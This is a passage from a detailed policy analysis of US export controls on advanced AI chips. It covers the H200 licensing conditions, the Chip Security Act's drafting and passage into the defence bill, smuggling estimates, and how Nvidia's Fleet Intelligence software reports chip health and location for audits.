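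### Deals with the Gulf states and China

The Trump administration negotiated with particular buyers and sellers instead of setting caps for everyone. In May 2025, the same week it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it announced large data-centre projects with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department said approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chips' location must be verified or whether anyone counts them.

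Tom's Hardware reports that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, required the Gulf buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. This commercial condition roughly doubles the money a buyer must commit but doesn't make the chips harder to divert.

The first arrangement for China was also about money. In April 2025 the administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. It reversed course in July. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The announced terms included no security, testing or location condition.

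The H200 is a more powerful chip, with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers in China in return for 25 per cent. This time the government published the conditions, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter had to show that:

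- sales to China would not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them;
- the total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau would be no more than half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer had procedures for checking its own customers, and had disclosed any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries;
- no military or weapons user would receive the chips or have remote access to them;
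- an independent American laboratory would test each shipment in the United States before it left.

The laboratory may test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chip's computing power, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the application. This guards against exporters sending better chips than the licence allows, but it cannot show what happens to the chips afterwards. BIS required no location check and set no minimum standard for physical security. The exporter only had to describe the buyer's security arrangements. On paper, a Polish company seeking VEU status in 2025 faced more specific security requirements than a Chinese buyer of H200s in 2026. But BIS could still add conditions to an individual H200 licence, whereas a company with VEU status would have received later shipments without applying again.

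A location check would also have been of limited use here. The buyer is already in China, so the main concern is that the Chinese military might use the chips. To guard against that, BIS relies on the data centre that holds the chips to check its customers.

The 25 per cent payment is not in the H200 rule either. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for many domestic uses. Because the new policy covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there, an H200 made in Taiwan must enter the country before it can go to China. The testing condition therefore also allows the government to collect the tariff, which matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

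### Speed, durability and the cost of checking

An agency can act quickly by this route. BIS filed the H200 rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The Export Control Reform Act let BIS skip notice and comment, and Congress did not have to vote. But WilmerHale doubts that the Act clearly covers everything in the November 2026 rule, since BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. A condition on the sale of a chip, such as a requirement that it respond to location checks, is closer to what BIS has always regulated.

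The same freedom makes the rules easy to undo. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration abandoned it, and that administration then dropped its own first draft of a replacement. This is a particular problem for controls inside the chip, because a company that spent years developing new silicon in exchange for easier exports would need the reward to last at least that long. A company would risk less by developing a firmware update. Agency conditions are therefore better suited to location checks on existing chips than to secure meters or offline licensing, unless Congress or a long-term contract also guarantees the reward.

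BIS also has limited means to verify what companies tell it. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to oversee every product it controls. The 50,000 H100s allowed to a single middle-tier country would have cost $1.25 billion at an illustrative price of $25,000 each, more than five times the 2026 budget. Inspectors could not have counted chips regularly in some 120 such countries, which helps explain why both rules leave so much of the checking to others. The Diffusion Rule relied on operators' reports and outside assessors. The H200 rule relies on exporters and on laboratories that depend on testing fees for their income, although BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

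Delay-based location checks would be cheap by comparison, taking about 5 per cent of BIS's 2026 budget even at the top of the IAPS range. Staff would still have to investigate chips that responded too slowly or not at all, but they could start with those chips' sites instead of choosing among thousands of unverified reports.

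## The Chip Security Act

The Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule by announcement, which it could not do with an act of Congress. The Chip Security Act would put chip checks into statute by directing the department to require some way of detecting the diversion of AI chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and congressional leaders agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, when Eastland reported the agreement for Bloomberg, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

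### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

According to an estimate in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. The Action Fund campaigns for the bill and gives no range for the number of chips, so the figure is only a rough guide. As a partial check, a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through South-East Asian ports over three months. A year at that rate would come to $4 billion, a little below the Action Fund's range.

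Some larger figures measure other things. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who think over a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia designed such chips to sell legally in China, and lawful sales may account for part of that total. CSIS also mentions an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC. Checks on Nvidia's exports would not have caught those chips, and later versions of the bill exempt foundries that only make other companies' designs.

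Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor to import the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment can be a handful of GPUs or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called smuggling "just a fact" and worried that the cases his agency caught were "just the tip of the iceberg".

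The criminal cases are few compared with these estimates. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charge is right, diversion can begin inside a major American manufacturer as well as with shell companies abroad. The Action Fund also cites a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million over software that the Chinese military used to simulate hypersonic missiles, but checks on chips would not have prevented that case.

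BIS can also act without a prosecution. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on the Entity List with six other South-East Asian firms (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A listing restricts future sales but does not recover chips already exported.

### How the text changed

Cotton's original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Exporters could verify a chip's location with software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

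The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Chip Security Act* of 15 July 2025 extended the deadline to a year and listed what would satisfy the requirement. An exporter could rely on the timed reply to a trusted server, on periodic on-site audits or inventories, or on certificates in which a US-headquartered company stated that it could account for all its chips and kept them under continuous, secure control. The draft also changed "outfitted with" a mechanism to "secured by" one, wording that an auditor's visit can satisfy.

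The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as the possible mechanisms in that version. Companies that make, sell or transfer the chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request. Commerce would have to tell Congress how well the mechanisms worked.

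In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the House bill, proposed a text with these features as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment may differ in detail from the text the committee approved.

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
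| Chips covered | Export classes 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | The same classes, limited to products marketed for AI data centres | Similar classes, limited to data-centre products; no ordinary processors or network switches |
| What a check must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that verifies location | Timed location checks, on-site audits or inventories, certificates from US companies, other methods | The same list, with certificates also open to others that Commerce considers reliable |
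| Main deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Within two years; the same duty | Within two years, then yearly for three; Commerce may require them |
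| Waiver | None | Yes, with seven days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Under the 2025 texts, a licence holder who learned that a chip declared for Malaysia was in Thailand had to report it. The June 2026 text covers only illegal diversion to a country of concern, meaning one under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. This narrower scope suits timed location checks, which can rule out China more easily than they can confirm an address. But smugglers may first move chips between two permitted countries, and BIS would lose an early warning if nobody had to report that move.

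Cotton's bill could also have led to controls that limit what a chip can do. Commerce and the Defense Department were to study ways to verify what a chip was computing and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase that could cover an off-switch or a throttle. A discussion draft from August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), contains neither item. The 2026 text keeps a study of tamper prevention and a general clause for other methods, and lets Commerce decide whether to require anything afterwards. It also corrects an error in both 2025 House drafts, which allowed two years for the study but made its results due after one.

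The bill became stricter in one respect. The 2025 texts let Commerce demand records only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. The June 2026 text extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips, which would include a server maker such as Super Micro. Every version would let Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and current user.

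People familiar with the December negotiations told Bloomberg that the bill had changed little. Eastland describes the agreed version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion. The inclusion of inventory monitoring suggests that the final text, like the House versions, will accept checks that don't use any feature of the chip.

If the President signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and it kept the June deadlines, Commerce would have to report to Congress by mid-July 2027, propose rules by mid-September and issue the final rule by 20 December. Commerce would finish its first study of stronger mechanisms by December 2028 and could take until December 2030 to require any. The main requirement applies to shipments, so it would cover chips already installed abroad only if someone re-exported or transferred them.

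### From the AI Action Plan to the defence bill

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern. The recommendation did not commit anyone to making a rule, but it let Republican sponsors present the bill as the President's own policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill supported the plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry's comments.

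The committee voted a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's bill record, *Chip Security Act*, gives a tally of 42–0. The bill then needed a vote of the full House, and its sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) as a faster way to pass it. The NDAA sets military policy, and Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

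The Senate's main package of amendments to the NDAA would include the Chip Security Act and two tougher bills, according to a 15 July 2026 news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chinese embassy denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

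Democrats had already blocked debate on the Senate bill on 14 July, citing its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version had no comparable restrictions on chip exports. The chip bills therefore depended on what negotiators for the two chambers put in the final text.

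Two events in November 2026 helped the bills. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January, and Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the espionage allegation unfounded. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the White House had contributed language to the AI Overwatch Act and technical comments on the MATCH Act, but had endorsed none of the three bills.

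Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, shortly before opening a hearing with Huang. That morning, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 per cent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought the President would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Scott's approval presumably improves the odds, but both chambers still have to pass the bill.

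A chip measure can fail late in the legislative process, as the GAIN AI Act did in the previous year's defence bill. The Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips. Supporters argued that every chip sold abroad was one that American developers could not use. Opponents, as Mondaq summarises them, doubted that there was a shortage at home and expected the rule to push US partners towards rival suppliers. The Senate had passed the Act within its defence bill by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

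The House bill had no equivalent. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure, with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final text, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the measure, and Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill.

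The Chip Security Act entered the final negotiations in the same position, in the Senate text but not the House's. The change in the White House's position and the scandal at Nvidia explain more of the different outcome so far than the bill's lower cost to Nvidia does. The bill would cost Nvidia less because it doesn't ban any sales or give any customers priority, but that can't be the main reason negotiators have kept it, since they have also kept the AI Overwatch Act, which would cost Nvidia far more.

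### Industry's objections and the replies

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. The semiconductor association has also called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman repeats that phrase in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026).

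The claim that location checks themselves are infeasible has become hard to defend. Researchers have demonstrated them on H100s, and Transformer reports that IAPS estimates companies could deploy the system in as little as six months. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, which it plans to require of neoclouds abroad, can locate processors for government audits. CSIS reports that critics warn major chip changes take two or three years, but the House texts specify that Commerce need not require new location hardware.

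A better objection is that location checks are untested. A demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how a system would perform against smugglers across thousands of sites. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may simply be switched off. It adds that owners could fool a check with proxies or artificial delays. This is true of checks that rely on internet addresses, but in a timed check, added delay only makes a chip look farther away, and a proxy in the approved country can't respond as the chip without its private key.

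Some of the assurances come from start-ups that sell chip verification and would gain a market if Congress made it compulsory, so their claims about readiness need independent testing. CSIS wants NIST, the federal standards agency, to test the technology before any mandate and separate what is workable from "unproven startup claims". The June 2026 text would partly meet this request by requiring Commerce to consult industry and outside experts, and to recommend technically feasible and cost-effective mechanisms, before it wrote the rule. But Commerce would have only 210 days, and the text gives NIST no specific role.

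CSIS says that designing an entirely new leading AI chip costs $500 million to $700 million or more, but it also cites an estimate of under $1 million for a firmware update for location checks. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million through 2031. It expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information, the threshold at which federal law treats a private mandate as expensive.

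However, the budget office gives no figure for what is probably the largest expense, licensed exporters' spending on the mechanisms themselves. It does not count new licence conditions as mandates, because nobody has a right to an export licence. CSIS lists audits, incident procedures and extra work for legal, engineering and sales staff. These could easily cost more than the firmware, especially for a company that chose regular site visits over automated checks.

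The former congressman in Townhall bases his case about lost sales on what happened to satellites. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying F-35 fighters, partly because of American control of the embedded software.

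Those shipments are well above the 200,000 AI chips a year that the Action Fund says Huawei can make, a figure it uses to argue that China depends on Western hardware. But all 572,000 went to customers in China, where the US government already restricts sales of the best American chips, so they don't show that a buyer in Malaysia or Germany would switch to Huawei to avoid a location check. The satellite precedent is more relevant to the possible loss of foreign buyers, though the satellite rules were much stricter and required military licensing for every sale.

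Supporters expect verification to increase exports. Senator Tom Cotton argued in his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* that better security would let the country keep expanding access to its technology. The Action Fund argues that without verification, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which send customers to Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. This is plausible, but no version of the bill guarantees looser export controls. Each version asks Commerce only to recommend them for chips with good security mechanisms, and the July 2025 draft adds the possibility of faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to lead BIS to deny more licences.

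Nvidia's main public objection concerns security and trust. It says its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should never have any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the bill's protections when it replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. Cotton's original bill had no such language and called for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips, so Nvidia had some reason for concern in May 2025. The later texts provide that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, but they do not ban one, and the 2026 text expressly leaves the department's other export powers intact.

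The House texts give similar protection against measures that would harm a chip's cybersecurity, but in 2026 Huizenga's text narrowed this to measures that would "meaningfully" harm it. CSIS notes that any feature that reports to an outside server gives attackers a new target. A timed check needs only a short signed reply, so the added risk should be small if the firmware is sound. An audit or inventory adds no risk to the chip, but it requires letting outsiders into the building.

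Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location verification is useful only while Washington wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and he doubted that it would for much longer. Licensing records partly support his doubt. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. That is about six times the Action Fund's estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 deliveries. Smugglers also trade in newer chips that no Chinese company can buy legally.

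### Votes gained and assurance lost

There is little sign that the looser definition won many votes directly. The House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban some sales outright, by 42–2 in January 2026, and the Chip Security Act by 42–0 in March. The revisions probably helped more in the private negotiations. They addressed the objection about data centres without an internet connection, gave the trade groups part of the feasibility review they had asked for and removed the study of off-switches. They also allowed the administration to help with the drafting before it had decided whether to support the bill.

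How much assurance the bill lost depends on which of its accepted mechanisms BIS allows for which companies. A certificate from a large American cloud company about chips in its own buildings is probably adequate, since the company has custody of the chips and a great deal to lose. The same certificate from a new distributor in Malaysia would add little assurance, because smugglers already produce convincing paperwork. Huizenga's text lets Commerce set different requirements by region and company, so Commerce could accept certificates from the cloud company and demand timed checks from the distributor.

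An inventory can be a strong check if the inspector does it properly. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector picks chips at random from the declared list and has each one sign a random number with its private key. The probability of finding at least one missing after *n* picks is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63 per cent after 100 picks and 95 per cent after 300. If the operator chooses which racks to open, or the inspector only counts server cases, the probability could be close to zero. Even a good inventory covers only the day of the visit, whereas a server can repeat a timed check every hour.

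Inspections would catch the shell companies that Grunewald described, because those companies have no data centre to show. Inspectors would have to visit soon after delivery, before the company disappeared. No version of the Act sets a minimum frequency for audits or requires inspectors to authenticate individual chips, so Commerce would decide both in its rule. A later administration could not repeal the Act on its own, but it could write a rule that accepted annual certificates from almost everyone.

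## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced its own location requirement for neoclouds from outside the United States. They would have to run Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software for data-centre GPUs. No statute or regulation required this, but Nvidia can set such a condition because it decides who gets its chips. In August 2025 the company had argued publicly against building controls into its chips, and the software had been optional for most of the time since then.

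### From objection to requirement

David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, objected to proposals for hardware that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post appeared shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

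Reber's main argument was that a kill switch is a single point of failure, so an attacker who learned to trigger it could shut down chips in air-traffic radar or hospital scanners. He said the law rightly expects companies to fix vulnerabilities instead of creating them. He cited Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry had worked together to eliminate, and gave Clipper as an example of a built-in control that failed. He also argued that kill switches would damage trust in American technology.

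Some supporters of chip controls had pointed to smartphones, whose owners can locate or wipe them remotely. Reber replied that those are optional software features under the user's control, whereas a hard-wired switch is permanent. He compared the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

These arguments are good ones against an off-switch but much weaker against a location check, which cannot stop a chip from working. Reber did not discuss location checks separately. He also left room for monitoring software, as long as it ran "with the user's knowledge and consent".

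In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software of that kind, which it first marketed as GPU Health. Nvidia promised operators better information about power use, overheating and faults, and repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It did not mention smuggling. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, said the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that a smuggler could decline to install it.

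Nvidia released the software generally on 11 May 2026, free of charge, after trials with customers that included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

The first reported condition applied only to South-East Asia. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, said computing providers there had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers, and told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services with customers outside China.

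The 30 November announcement went further, covering non-US neoclouds everywhere, regardless of partner status. Nvidia has kept to Reber's position on kill switches but has given up the principle that monitoring should be optional, at least for these customers. They still install the software themselves and can read its code, but a company that refuses it may lose its supply of chips.

### What the software reports

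The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. It then creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website, and the agent exchanges the token for a credential that lets it send data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent's settings, described in Nvidia's *Configuration*, determine what it sends and how often:

| Data | Default interval | Can the operator turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
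| Health and usage, such as power, temperature, memory use and errors | One minute | Yes |
| Inventory of the machine's hardware and software | One hour | Yes |
| Attestation of the GPU's firmware and configuration | One day | Yes |

The operator can also remove a machine from the service with a single command, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. This is reasonable in a maintenance tool, since the owner has good reason to keep it working. A compliance tool needs some settings that the operator is not allowed to change, and Nvidia's manual marks none as compulsory.

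Attestation is the hardest of these reports to fake, because the chip signs the measurements with its own key. The agent also obtains a one-time number from Nvidia's service, presumably to stop an operator from resubmitting an old signed report. But according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation for three older generations that it also monitors, Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper, which include the A100, L40 and H100. For those chips, the service relies on what the agent reads from the server, which the operator controls. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under an open-source licence, so customers can check what it collects, but a dishonest customer can also use the code to write a convincing imitation of the agent.

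Investigators have so far traced chips from older generations. According to Tom's Hardware, the non-profit C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and AD102-series (Ada Lovelace) GPUs moving through regional trade routes. Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on any of these chips, so many chips of interest to BIS are types that the tool can check only weakly. The sample does not show what smugglers buy now, because Blackwell chips were new or unavailable for most of that period.

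Where attestation is available, it would help inspectors detect dummy servers. US prosecutors say that people associated with Super Micro helped to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, using false paperwork and dummy server shells, and shipped the real machines onward after inspections. An inspector who counts cases might accept an empty shell, but it could not produce a signed attestation because it has no GPU.

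### How Nvidia establishes location

Attestation identifies a GPU and checks its firmware, but it doesn't establish where the GPU is. A GPU that an operator moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen could send its daily attestation over a private network link and still pass. Nvidia therefore needs another way to locate GPUs, and its technical documents are vague about how it would do this.

Nvidia's documents describe a "compute zone", a label for a group of machines at the same site. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the agent sends this label to the service, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". The operator can choose whether to supply a label when enrolling a machine. An operator who moved a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen could leave the Malaysian label in place. The release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, also mention a location field for machines and zones but don't explain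 how the service fills it in.

Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates location from data about the GPU and from network delays. How far an auditor could trust that estimate depends on what Nvidia times:

- If it times a reply that the chip itself signs, the operator cannot make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia.
- If it only times its connection to the agent, the operator could have a computer in Malaysia answer in the agent's place.

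Only the weaker version currently seems possible with the H100 and older chips, because Fleet Intelligence does not get signed measurements from them. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will check location during audits.

A diverted machine that stops reporting at least leaves a gap in the record. The dashboard shows what share of machines has been online over the past ten days, and the service keeps data for a year by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. An operator can have the service remove machines that have been offline for a long time, but Nvidia says these still appear in inventory reports. BIS could ask to see the missing GPUs in person. Repairs and power cuts will cause gaps for honest operators too. If 1 per cent of a 50,000-GPU fleet were offline, an auditor would have 500 missing GPUs to check, which is still far easier than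 inspecting the whole fleet.

### Who sees the results

The operator sees its own fleet on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. It can download the inventory as a spreadsheet or, since version 1.5, request a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. BIS could use the signature to confirm that nobody had edited the report after Nvidia's service produced it, but not to detect whether the operator had given the service a false location.

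Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that customers will use the tool to verify their products "for BIS audits". This suggests that operators will send BIS reports during audits, not a continuous feed. Accounts differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs wrote that the company can tell when its chips are in a forbidden region, while Tom's Hardware says it does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The data goes to a service Nvidia runs, so the company's access probably depends more on its agreements with customers than on any technical barrier.

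Nvidia cannot use Fleet Intelligence to disable a chip. The agent reads and sends data but has no function for changing the GPU's settings or stopping its work. Outsiders can confirm this from the published code, but that code does not include the GPU's firmware, so it cannot settle every suspicion about the chip. If the service located a GPU in Shenzhen, Nvidia could tell BIS and refuse to sell the buyer any more, but the GPU would keep running.

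### Coverage and missing terms

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It has not said how many of these belong to non-US neoclouds, and Lambda, one of the early users, is American. There is also no public estimate of how many GPUs non-US neoclouds own, so the share covered by the tool cannot be calculated.

NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds* reports that Firmus, a neocloud, is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for 170,000 Nvidia accelerators, due to open between 2027 and 2028. Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, expects to have more than 62,000 GPUs in New Zealand by mid-2027. Together they would have about 232,000 chips, more than twice the number Fleet Intelligence now covers worldwide.

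One customer may have bought more GPUs than Fleet Intelligence covers today. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. If each GPU cost $40,000, including its share of the server, Megaspeed would have bought 115,000 of them. CNAS estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which is also more than the tool covers.

Coverage should grow as the neoclouds do, and its quality should improve, since the new campuses will mostly use GPU generations that support attestation. The pace depends on terms that Nvidia had not published when it announced the requirement. Nvidia gave no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid, and no enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It is also unclear whether neoclouds must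 enrol the GPUs they already own. Similarly, Nvidia did not say whether its earlier condition for South-East Asia required existing partners to enrol to keep their status. Nvidia's technical documents give no error rate for the location estimate and cite no independent test of it.

If the requirement covers only new purchases, it won't apply to chips that are already in the wrong place. It will also miss many buyers, because Nvidia has named only neoclouds, and C4ADS found that restricted processors had reached China through research initiatives and shell companies. Nvidia's inspectors will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of these other buyers, but Nvidia has not said how many sites they visit or how they choose them.

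### Megaspeed and the hearings in Congress

American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one."

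Even an accurate count of chips may be out of date a month later. By April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia had ended its contract and given 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another provider. That would be enough for about 32,000 GPUs at the ratio of power to chips that Firmus plans for Batam. Any GPUs that Megaspeed had there would have had to be moved, and a continuous record of each chip is most valuable during such a move. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List a week before Nvidia announced its requirement.

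Congress was also about to question Nvidia's leaders on whether the company's advanced chips had reached China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, Huang was to meet three House committees behind closed doors on 1 December, and Tim Teter, the general counsel, was to meet them the next day. Huang was then to appear at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. Espionage allegations about a woman close to him had intensified the scrutiny, and Nvidia's board had set up an independent committee to investigate them.

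Alongside the Fleet Intelligence requirement, Nvidia announced a chief compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. It also created the post of vice-president for global intelligence and national security, whose team will assess the risks of products, services and customers. According to Business Standard, the company said it had always supported giving customers in the United States and allied countries "first and best access" to leading chips. That claim is hard to reconcile with its campaign a year earlier against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers first.

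The hearings probably determined the date of the announcement, but they do not explain the whole policy, since Nvidia had developed the location feature a year earlier and had already imposed the condition in South-East Asia. The Chip Security Act gave Nvidia a longer-term reason. If Congress makes some form of checking compulsory, a company that already has a tool in use will find it easier to persuade the Commerce Department to accept that tool, and may avoid having to adopt somebody else's.

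eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* offers another explanation. It connects the requirement to the government's new remote-access rules and to Nvidia's own limit on renting capacity to Chinese customers. Location data would be of little help with either. Under the 51 per cent limit, a provider with 100,000 GPUs could rent up to 49,000 of them to customers in China. If it rented out 60,000, the GPUs would be in the same building and just as busy, and only the provider's customer records would show the breach.

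### What a seller can enforce

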